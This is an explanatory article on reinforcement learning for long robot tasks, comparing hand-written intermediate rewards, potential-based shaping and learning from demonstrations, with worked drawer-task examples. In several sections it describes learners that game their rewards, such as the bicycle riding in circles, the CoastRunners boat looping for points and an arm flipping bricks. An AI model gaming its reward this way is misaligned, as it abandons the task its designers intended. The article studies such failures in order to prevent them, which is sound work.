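# Learning from demonstrations versus hand-designed rewards in multi-step tasks

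## Why long tasks are hard to learn from a final reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to make actions that led to reward more likely. For many tasks, the simplest reward is one point when the job is done and nothing before that. This can work well for short tasks but tends to fail for long ones, because an untrained program acts more or less at random and so almost never finishes a long task and receives the point.

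Designers have two main ways around this problem. They can write extra rewards by hand for steps along the way, or they can record an expert doing the task and use the recordings to help train the program. Most of the relevant research comes from robotics, where even a simple household chore takes hundreds of small movements.

### Basic vocabulary

The *state* is the situation at one moment, which for a robot arm means the angles of its joints and the positions of the objects around it. An *action* is what the learner does at that moment, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left. The *policy* is the rule the learner uses to choose its next action from what it observes, and training changes this rule. After each action, the state changes and the learner receives a *reward*, which may be zero. A *rollout* is one attempt at the task.

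The aim of training is a high *return*, the sum of the rewards in a rollout, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks with γ = 0.98, and allowed it 250 actions (five seconds of movement) to build a tower of six. At that rate, a reward of 1 that is 250 actions away adds only 0.98²⁵⁰, or about 0.006, to the return.

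A *final reward*, which researchers usually call a sparse reward, arrives only when the learner completes the whole task. An *intermediate reward* arrives earlier, for apparent progress. Researchers call intermediate rewards dense when they come at nearly every step.

### The drawer task

A robot arm has to open a cabinet drawer, put an object from a table inside, and close the drawer. The final reward is 1 when the object is inside the closed drawer.

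A *sub-goal* is a condition the learner has to reach on the way to completing the task. The two sub-goals here are that the drawer is open and that the object is in it. A *stage* is the part of the task from the start to the first sub-goal, from one sub-goal to the next, or from the last sub-goal to the finish. The three stages here are opening the drawer, placing the object and closing the drawer.

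Suppose an untrained policy completes each stage it reaches one time in 100. It then completes all three in one rollout in a million (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). Until that happens, every rollout earns zero, so training has no basis for preferring one action to another. A rollout in which the robot opens the drawer and then drops the object scores the same as one in which the arm waves in the air.

If each stage earns a reward, the robot first opens the drawer after about 100 tries. Once it can do so reliably, every further try gives it a chance at the second stage, and it first places the object after about 100 of those. It first closes the drawer after about 100 more, for a total of around 300. At one minute per try on a physical robot, 300 tries take five hours, while a million take nearly two years without a break.

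One success is not enough to make a stage reliable. If the learner needs twenty, three stages at the original odds of 1 in 100 take 6,000 tries with stage rewards and 20 million without. In general, with K stages and a chance p of getting through each, the first success takes about K/p tries with stage rewards and 1/pᴷ without. Adding a fourth stage would therefore add 100 tries to the first success with stage rewards, but multiply the tries needed without them by 100.

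*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) discusses an Atari game in which the player collects keys and jewels in a series of chambers. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The paper treats the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of completing each of these five actions. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

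### How well the arithmetic holds up

The failure is easy to reproduce, even on tasks that are not very long. In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a final reward on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm pulls, pushes or picks up a cube. The success rates were 0%, 0% and 1%, compared with 93% to 96% using dense rewards handwritten by the simulator's makers.

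The remedy is less dependable than the arithmetic suggests. In *LEACL*, Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of reward on five simulated household tasks, one as simple as opening a drawer. They trained five policies for each kind of reward and tested each policy in 1,000 rollouts. The table gives the average success rates.

| Task | Final reward only | One reward per sub-goal | Hand-written dense reward |
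|---|---|---|---|
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 0.0% | 11.8% | 71.0% |
| Put the ketchup in the basket | 0.0% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| Turn on the stove and put the pot on it | 0.0% | 8.2% | 21.1% |
| Put the mug in the microwave and close it | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(The running text of the paper gives 32.8% for the bowl task with sub-goal rewards, which does not match its own table.)

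The middle column shows that rewarding the end of each subtask achieved very little, even though human experts had divided each task into two to six subtasks. Heravi and colleagues suggest that a single stage can be too hard to complete by chance. A reward for reaching the drawer brings the gripper close to the handle, but a random grasp still almost never succeeds. The reduction from a million tries to 300 therefore depends on the assumption that each stage has a one in 100 chance of success. If the true chance for one stage is one in a million, rewarding only the end of that stage doesn't make it easier to learn. The designer then has to divide the stage further, reward gradual progress within it, or make the stage itself easier.

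In Heravi and colleagues' method, a language model proposes subtasks and easier versions of each, for example by varying how far a drawer has to open. The robot practises the easier versions first, and its only reward is for completing them. Success rates with this method ranged from 60.6% to 99.8%.

A learner can still learn from a final reward alone if it succeeds by chance often enough, and intermediate rewards then mainly speed up learning. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) trained a learner on a small version of Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids a ghost. With rewards only for winning and losing, it won 0.1% of games after 500 training games, compared with 33.0% when each pellet also earned a point. After 2,500 training games, the win rates were 96.0% and 98.4%.

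### Credit assignment

Suppose the one-in-a-million rollout does occur. Of its hundreds of actions, some pulled the drawer open, one released the object in the right place, and many did nothing useful. The final reward is a single number for the whole rollout, so a simple training rule makes every action in it a little more likely, including the useless ones. Identifying the actions that helped requires comparing many rollouts.

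This is the problem of *credit assignment*, which Marvin Minsky raised in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes it as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Most methods use time as a stand-in for influence, giving an action more credit the closer it comes to the reward. In the drawer task, the final push therefore gets a lot of credit and the initial pull gets little, even though the push would have been pointless without the pull.

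A further difficulty is that the value of an early step depends on how well the policy performs the later ones. The survey illustrates this with a standard test in which the learner must pick up a key to open a door later. Picking up the key is worth nothing unless the policy goes on to open the door. Similarly, under the untrained policy above, a robot that has just opened the drawer still has only one chance in 10,000 of finishing, so opening the drawer adds almost nothing to the expected final reward. It becomes valuable only as the policy gets better at the later stages, which the robot rarely gets to practise.

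Credit assignment is a separate problem from *exploration*, the search for successful behaviour, although experiments often don't separate the two. Pignatelli and colleagues place the boundary at the first success, which exploration has to produce and credit assignment has to learn from. They cite several studies in which common algorithms fail to extract a reliable signal from a few isolated successes. They say it is an open question what share of successes a method needs before it starts to improve.

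Intermediate rewards help with both. Zhai and colleagues isolate the effect on credit with a procedure called value iteration, which knows the whole map in advance and so has nothing to explore. It gives each state a value V, meaning the best return obtainable from there, and repeatedly recalculates every value from the neighbouring ones:

V(s) ← max over actions of [r + γV(s′)]

where r is the reward for the action and s′ is the state to which it leads. Each round of recalculation carries news of a reward one step further back. In their example the goal lies eight steps from the start, so a final reward takes eight rounds to influence the first move. With rewards at two checkpoints on the way, three rounds are enough, because the first move only has to aim at the nearest checkpoint. The proof assumes checkpoints that the learner can pass only once and in a set order. Where several routes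 exist, the learner may also settle for one that is longer than necessary.

### Two remedies and what they ask of people

To write intermediate rewards by hand, a person has to decide which conditions count as progress, how to measure them and how large a reward to give for each. For the drawer, this might mean a small reward for moving the gripper towards the handle and a larger one for each centimetre that the drawer opens. A simulator can supply these distances exactly, but a physical robot needs sensors, or a camera and software to interpret the image. The person writing the rewards has to understand the task rather well, though nobody has to perform it. *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that fold towels, describes dense progress rewards as costly to obtain and poorly suited to work in which the robot has to backtrack and recover from mistakes.

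A poorly chosen intermediate reward can leave the learner worse off than having none. When Zhai and colleagues added a point for every move Pacman survived, the learner mostly dodged the ghost and left the food alone, and after 2,500 games it won only 12.9% of the time. This is a mild case of *reward hacking*, in which a learner gains reward through behaviour that does not accomplish the intended task.

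The other remedy is to learn from demonstrations. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states, usually with actions, in which an expert performs the task. The expert does not have to define progress, but must be able to do the task with equipment that records it, and someone has to discard the bad recordings. Nair and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations of block stacking in virtual reality and rejected more than half of their attempts because they had knocked over the tower when releasing a block.

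A learner can copy the expert's actions in a demonstration (behaviour cloning), infer a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be good (inverse reinforcement learning), or use the recording as a set of starting points. Salimans and Chen took the third approach. They placed their learner one jump away from the first key and let it practise until at least 20% of its attempts matched the demonstrator's score from there. They then moved the starting point back a little and repeated the process until they reached the beginning of the game. If a reward requires N correct actions in a row, this method cuts the learning time from exponential in N to quadratic. For 20 two-way choices, that means roughly 400 steps instead of a million. One demonstration was enough, but training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. The method also requires resetting the game to any recorded state,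 which is easy in a simulator but mostly impractical with a physical robot.

The two remedies combine well. On a stack of three blocks with only a final reward, Nair and colleagues got 0% from reinforcement learning without demonstrations, 1% from behaviour cloning and 99% from a method that used both. With four blocks, the combined method fell to 1%. Starting some of the training rollouts from states in the demonstrations raised that to 54%, still with only a final reward. A reward for each block in its place, without such starts, raised it to 91%. (The four-block figures rest on only two training runs per method.)

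### Decompositions and prerequisites

Both remedies often rely on a *decomposition*, a division of the task into sub-goals, which may or may not be ordered. A designer who rewards opening a drawer has already chosen a sub-goal, while methods that learn from demonstrations may have to find sub-goals in the recordings. Yang and colleagues, for instance, use a vision-language model to split 30 expert videos per task into stages, then train a reward on the result. *GORDON* (2026), which learns rewards from demonstrations without recorded actions, reports that a single learned reward for the full task was enough for short tasks but generally not for long ones, where the reward also had to include information about the stages.

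A *prerequisite* is a sub-goal that the learner must reach before another one can count. The robot must open the drawer before it can put the object in, and closing the drawer counts only once the object is inside. Other steps can happen in either order. For example, the robot could move the object next to the cabinet before or after it opens the drawer. Many methods ignore this and assume one fixed order.

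A robot can appear to make progress on a long task while missing a prerequisite. If the task is to put an object in a drawer, the drawer starts and ends closed, and from the front the two states may look the same. A robot that opens and closes the empty drawer makes many of the right movements and ends in what looks like the right state. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) make this problem the central concern of *RoboLongR*, and they train a reward that takes the history of the rollout into account. Their system combines demonstrations, learned intermediate rewards and a final reward. On 18 long tasks kept out of the reward's training, it succeeded 31.8% of the time on average, 9.2 percentage points ahead of the best alternative they tested.

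## Intermediate rewards written by hand

Designers usually write intermediate rewards for a task like the drawer by giving each stage its own formula and making later stages worth more, so that the learner gets more reward by advancing.

### A staged reward for the drawer

Suppose the drawer slides out by 20 cm. The table shows a reasonable first attempt. "Nearness" means 1 − tanh(5d), where d is a distance in metres and tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Nearness is 1 at contact, 0.54 at 10 cm and 0.01 at half a metre.

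| Situation | Reward at each step | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Object outside, drawer not fully open | 0.1 × nearness of gripper to handle + 0.2 × fraction of drawer open | 0 to 0.3 |
| Object outside, drawer fully open | 0.3 + 0.1 × nearness of gripper to object + 0.2 × nearness of object to drawer | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Object inside, drawer not closed | 0.6 + 0.3 × fraction of drawer closed | 0.6 to 0.9 |
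| Object inside, drawer closed | 1 | 1 |

The nearness terms guide the arm within a stage. The fixed amounts of 0.3 and 0.6 are bonuses for reaching a sub-goal. The multipliers are weights that the designer mostly has to guess.

The conditions in the left-hand column are essential because opening the drawer should earn reward only before the object is inside, and closing it only afterwards. Without them, a sum of all the terms would reward both at once, and the two terms would work against each other. A tutorial for Isaac Sim, a robot simulator, describes a related problem with a robot that has to drive in a commanded direction. If the reward adds a term for driving forward to a term for facing the right way, it behaves like a logical OR, because the robot can earn one term without the other. Multiplying the terms makes the reward depend on doing both, like a logical AND.

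The designer also has to make sure that finishing the task earns more than almost finishing it. The robot earns these rewards at every step, so if it leaves the drawer almost closed with the object inside, it keeps earning nearly 0.9 per step. With γ = 0.98 and no time limit, the discounted total is up to 0.9/(1 − 0.98) = 45. If closing the drawer ends the rollout with a single reward of 1, the robot earns much more by never closing it. The designer could let the rollout continue after success with a reward of 1 per step, or raise the final reward above 45.

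*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) used a similarly structured reward. A simulated arm had 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps, to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The reward was up to 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the first brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, up to 0.5 for carrying it towards the second brick, and 1 for a finished stack.

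They compared four versions of this reward. With the final reward alone, the arm learned nothing. With a bonus for grasping, it learned to grasp, but slowly. A second bonus for reaching the brick made that much faster, but the arm still did not learn to stack. It learned the whole task only with the full version, which had distance terms that changed smoothly as the arm moved.

Starting positions also mattered a lot. When some rollouts began with the brick already in the gripper, all three versions with intermediate rewards worked better, and even the simple grasping bonus produced some policies that could stack. When rollouts began at random points along the path of an already trained policy, the final reward alone was enough.

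On a physical robot, joint sensors give the position of the gripper, but the designer has to add a sensor or a visible marker for the drawer and a camera for the object. The last row of the drawer table is particularly hard to check because no outside camera can see an object in a closed drawer. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would need extra equipment to locate the bricks on a real robot.

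A simple reward can still be practical. Popov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two physical robots learned to pull open a door in about two hours. The reward had two terms, one for the distance from the robot's hook to the handle and one for how far the door was from the desired angle. The arm and the door started in the same positions every time, which made the task easier.

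### Three documented exploits

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer to the goal, without an equal penalty for moving away. The program learned to ride in circles, because part of every circle leads towards the goal and earns the reward again.

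The eventual solution used one neural network for balance and another for steering towards a target 1,000 metres away. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), researchers some twenty years later trained a single policy to do both, using newer algorithms and no shaping. A designer who uses shaping may therefore be accepting its risks to make up for a weak learning algorithm.

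The second case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a program trained on this score. It found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

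Popov and colleagues ran into three problems while designing their block-stacking reward:

- The rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to hold the brick in a way that made stacking impossible.
- The arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward.
- The arm flipped the brick over, because the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point. Turning the brick raised that point, so the arm collected the grasping reward.

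The last one is an ordinary programming error. The second is harder to foresee, because the stacking reward really is larger. But an arm that has never completed a stack has no experience of that reward, and it learns from experience that letting go of the brick reduces its reward.

### Tuning by trial and error

Designers usually discover such mistakes by training a policy and watching what it does, then change the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

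They then studied the practice in a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The learner can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to avoid being hungry for as many of the game's 200 steps as possible. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

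Thirty people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for a game. Every available algorithm could learn the game from a reward given only for not being hungry, but 97% of participants added intermediate rewards.

Of the designers, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the best policy for the actual task. Many of these rewards worked in some layouts. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the submissions were valid, compared with 47% when the corners were opposite. A designer who tested only on an easy layout could therefore have missed the problem.

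The most common cause was ranking situations by how good they seemed, which 83% of participants did. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Because the learner maximises the sum of rewards over time, its best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Doing so gives 0.3 at almost every step, while walking to the food risks becoming thirsty as well as hungry, which gives −1 per step. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate.

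Booth and colleagues also found that rewards can be *overfitted*, meaning they work well with the algorithm or settings used to tune them and badly with others. They trained learners on 5,196 different rewards, once with γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0.8, and ranked the rewards by how well the learners did at the actual task. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). One reward led to roughly 5,000 to 20,000 steps without hunger over all of training at γ = 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 at γ = 0.8.

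The check for overfitting covered the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case the discarded reward scored 138,092 and the submitted one 1,031.

This 68% probably overstates the problem. Participants counted as overfitting if a reward they had discarded beat the one they kept by a wide margin with any one of the three algorithms, but they only had to make the reward work with the algorithm they chose. The 53% figure is more worrying because Booth and colleagues computed the best policies directly, so it doesn't depend on how well a particular algorithm learned. Both figures come from a single game, but its reward had only four numbers to set, and a designer of robot rewards can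 get many more wrong.

### Reward code written by language models

A language model can take over some of this tuning. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and asked it to write several reward functions as code. The system trained a policy with each function and measured how well the policy did the task. It then gave GPT-4 the best function, along with statistics from training, and asked for improved versions. After several rounds, the rewards beat ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

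This search is still trial and error, but much faster. It needs a reliable measure of success to choose among the candidate rewards, a simulator whose state the code can read, and enough computing power for many training runs. It could also overfit to a particular learning algorithm, in the way Booth and colleagues describe, because it tests rewards with only that algorithm.

Two systems from 2026 use the model more narrowly. Heravi and colleagues use it to divide up the task, as described earlier. In *IG-RFT*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2026) write the reward formula themselves and use a vision-language model to label the subtasks in recorded demonstrations. Both systems depend on the model to divide the task sensibly, but not to choose the weights of a dozen distance terms.

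### Shaping with a potential function

The bicycle and the boat went in circles because they could earn the same reward again and again. A simplified drawer task shows how this happens. Suppose the robot can open the drawer, put the object in and close the drawer, each in a single action. Closing the drawer with the object inside ends the rollout and earns a final reward of 2. With γ = 0.9, this reward arrives on the third action and is worth 0.9² × 2 = 1.62 at the start.

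Now add a bonus of 1 every time the robot opens the drawer. Finishing the task is worth 1 + 1.62 = 2.62. Opening and closing the empty drawer forever earns the bonus on every other action, which is worth

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26

The best policy is therefore to play with the drawer and leave the object on the table.

At γ = 0.9, a bonus below 0.38 would solve the problem, but the safe size depends on the discount factor. With a bonus of 0.3, finishing is worth 1.92 and the loop 1.58. If γ rises to 0.98, the same bonus makes finishing worth 2.22 and the loop 7.58, so the agent earns more by looping.

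Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem whatever the discount factor. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. The theorem states that the optimal policies with this extra reward are exactly the optimal policies without it. This holds for any choice of Φ, as long as potentials are bounded and are zero wherever a rollout ends.

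The proof is short. Take a rollout that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. For a rollout that ends after T steps, this leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

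In a rollout that ends, the first part is zero because the potential is zero at the end. In a rollout that never ends, γᵀ approaches zero as T grows (for γ below 1), so the first part does too. In both cases the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀).

This total depends only on where the rollout started. From any given state s, the expected return of every policy and every possible first action changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the best policy and the best first action stay the same.

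For the drawer task, Φ can be 0 when the drawer is closed and empty, 1 when it is open and empty, 2 when it is open with the object inside, and 0 after the episode ends.

| Action | Extra reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open the empty drawer | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 |
| Close the empty drawer | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Put the object in | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0 |
| Close the drawer on the object | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |

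Opening and closing the empty drawer now earns 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, however often the robot does it. Finishing the task earns 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × (2 − 2) = 1.62, the same as without shaping.

The last action earns nothing overall, but if the robot instead stops with the drawer open and the object inside, it receives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of −2 if it waits forever. Finishing is therefore better by 2, as in the original task.

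The staged reward at the beginning of this section works differently, because the robot earns it for being in a good state. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls this direct reward shaping and contrasts it with a potential-based reward, which the learner earns for improvement. A designer can convert the staged reward into a potential-based one by using the numbers in the staged table as potentials, setting the potential to zero at the end and adding a separate final reward. The robot then no longer benefits from leaving the drawer almost closed.

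Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make the learner's best policy a bad one for the original task unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the analysis to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

### Limits of the guarantee

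The condition about endings is easy to get wrong. Suppose a safety stop ends the rollout whenever the arm hits the cabinet, and the program keeps the potential of the last state instead of setting it to zero. A robot that opens the drawer, puts the object in and then hits the cabinet earns 0.9³ × 2 = 1.46, nearly as much as the 1.62 it would earn by finishing. If the designer doubles all the potentials, hitting the cabinet earns 2.92 and finishing still earns 1.62, so the best policy under this reward is to crash on purpose.

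The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly the learner finds the best policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, examined how the potential affects learning in algorithms that keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return after taking each action in each state. The paper compares a learner that receives potential-based shaping with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. Given the same experiences, both make identical updates. If they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as nearly all such algorithms do, they also behave identically. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate of how good each state is, and the learner needs time to correct a bad estimate.

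In the bicycle task, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, so Φ = −1,000 when the goal is 1,000 metres away. With γ = 0.99, a rider who makes no progress receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 per step. Moving a metre closer gives 10.99 and moving a metre away gives 9.01, so moving closer is still the best choice. But a learner that starts with all its estimates at zero and explores little will keep repeating the first action it tries, because a reward of about 10 raises that action's estimate above the others.

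In Wiewiora's terms, this learner started with estimates that were far too low. He notes that such a learner may need time exponential in the size of the task to reach the goal even once. Estimates that are too high are much safer in a deterministic environment, because each action the learner tries turns out worse than estimated, so it moves on to another. Adding 2,000 to every potential except the one at the end would have this effect in the bicycle task, since making no progress would then bring a penalty of 10 per step.

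The ideal potential is the value function V(s), the best return obtainable from each state. The course notes *Reward Shaping* show that this choice makes the value of every state zero under the shaped reward. For the simplified drawer, the potentials are 1.62, 1.8 and 2. Each correct action earns 0, while closing the empty drawer earns 0.9 × 1.62 − 1.8 = −0.34, so the learner can find the best action by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew V would not need to train anything, so in practice Φ is a rough approximation of V that a person writes or a program learns from demonstrations.

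Sub-goals are an obvious basis for such an approximation. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) report that giving a high potential only to the sub-goal states did not work well, because the learner loses the potential as soon as it leaves a sub-goal. They instead based the potential on the number of sub-goals reached so far, and proved that the theorem still holds when Φ depends on the history of the rollout. With human-supplied sub-goals, this potential sped up learning on two navigation tasks and a robot picking task.

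Counting has a weakness on the drawer task, however, because the count stays at 1 if the robot opens the drawer and then closes it empty. With a potential equal to the count, the penalty for closing the drawer is only 0.1 instead of 1, and reopening it earns nothing. The shaping still doesn't change the optimal policy, but it no longer indicates that the learner has undone a prerequisite.

The theorem preserves the best policy for the original reward even when that reward is wrong. In OpenAI's account of CoastRunners, the score was the original reward, so adding a potential to it would have left circling in the lagoon just as attractive. DeepMind (2020) instead describes the score as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, which suggests that a better form of shaping would have fixed the problem. That is true if the program also had a reward for finishing the race.

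### A potential for subtasks in IG-RFT

Su and colleagues use potentials in this way on a physical two-armed robot, for tasks that include packing a parcel and moving drinks from a container to a shelf. They start with a large pre-trained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, then train it with demonstrations, reinforcement learning and human corrections.

For subtasks, the reward at step t is

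Φ(t/T) − Φ((t − 1)/T)

where T is the length of the rollout. Φ is a smooth staircase that rises around the time when each subtask ends, with a higher step for a more important subtask. A second reward gives each step of a successful rollout an equal share of 1.

This formula omits γ, which is consistent with the rest of the method because Su and colleagues calculate returns with γ = 1. The omission would matter in a method that discounts later rewards. In the simplified drawer task with γ = 0.9, omitting γ gives the robot 1 for opening the drawer and 1 for putting the object in, for a discounted total of 1.9. Closing the drawer adds 2 − 2 = 0, so the robot gains nothing by finishing. With potentials twice as large, it would earn more by stopping before it closed the drawer.

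A more important difference from the original theorem is that this Φ depends on elapsed time and not directly on the robot's state. The notes in *Reward Shaping* give a version of the theorem for potentials that change over time, but computing t/T requires the final length of the rollout, and the staircase requires the times at which subtasks ended. The reward is therefore a way of labelling recorded rollouts. Its total is Φ(1) − Φ(0), so two successful rollouts with the same staircase height receive the same amount for subtasks, spread differently over their steps.

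Su and colleagues say that the steadily increasing potential prevents reward hacking. It does prevent an agent from being rewarded twice for the same increase, but the reward is only as good as the labels that determine where the increases occur.

On the two hardest tasks, packing a parcel and shelving drinks, the full system succeeded in 17 and 14 of 20 trials, respectively. Removing the subtask reward lowered these counts to 11 and 9, while removing the reward spread over the whole rollout lowered them to 15 and 12. The subtask reward appears to matter more, although with so few trials the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

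## What demonstrations supply

Copying the expert's actions is the use of a demonstration that depends most on the expert being right. Guiding exploration depends on it least, because a separate final reward still determines what counts as success. Inferring a reward falls in between.

### Copying the expert's actions

Behaviour cloning treats each step of a demonstration as a training example that pairs a state with the expert's action. Thirty demonstrations of 250 steps each give 7,500 examples. Training adjusts the policy to match the expert's actions as closely as possible. This requires no reward or exploration, so the learner doesn't have to find a rare success by chance.

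When a policy trained on demonstrations acts on its own, the chance that it makes at least one mistake grows with the length of the task. If it has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, it completes 100 steps without one 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 250 steps only 8% of the time.

One mistake does not always ruin the task, but it tends to cause others. If the gripper misses the drawer handle by two centimetres, the robot is in a state that no recording contains, because the expert never missed. The robot's next action is then more likely to be wrong, which takes the arm further from anything the expert did. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

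Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let J be the total cost of a rollout of T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the chance that the learned policy π chooses a different action from the expert policy π*, measured in the states that the expert visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

One factor of T is there because the policy has T chances to slip, and the other because a slip can spoil all the remaining steps, of which there are up to T. Suppose ε is 0.1% and every action after the first slip is wrong. The policy then makes 4.9 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the mistakes. If slips had no effect on later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

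The bound assumes very little about the task, so it has to allow for a learner that never recovers from a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do have this quadratic growth. They also give a practical example from Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person drove laps, and a simple policy learned from them to steer using the screen image. Recording more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to get back from the edge.

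Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and go back to step 2.

DAgger gives the learner examples of the situations its own mistakes lead to. In a kart-racing test, the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, where it had no example to follow. A policy trained with DAgger learned to get free.

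With enough rounds, DAgger's bound is J(π*) + uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in the states that the learned policies visit. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the robot drops the object on the table, an expert could pick it up again in a few steps, so u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. But if the object falls behind the cabinet, where even the expert can't retrieve it, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

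DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training and can give the right action for situations the learner has reached. This is fairly easy when the expert is steering with a joystick from an image of a race track, but harder when the expert has to specify how the joints of a robot arm should move.

### Does the error have to compound?

Later work has shown that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic in some settings and too optimistic in others. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses whole demonstrations instead of single steps, for cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more when it gives the expert's action less probability. If there is enough training data to leave only a 2% chance that the policy departs from a deterministic expert anywhere in a rollout, the policy loses at most 2% of the available reward, however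 long the rollout is.

With n demonstrations and a set Π of candidate policies, the expected loss is at most on the order of

R log|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible total reward. For a final reward of 1, R is 1 and the length of the task drops out. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to the length, which is as good as DAgger's guarantee. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the cloned policy worse relative to the expert.

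The result assumes that Π contains the expert's policy and that the learner uses the same policy at every step, not a separately trained one for each. A longer task can also be more complicated, which may require a larger Π and therefore more demonstrations. This is more likely for a household chore with six different subtasks than for walking for twice as long.

The bounds above depend on the chance that the policy picks exactly the expert's action. This makes sense for a choice between four buttons, but a robot that has to move 1.37 cm will practically never choose exactly that number. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves. The proof uses two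 systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of them.

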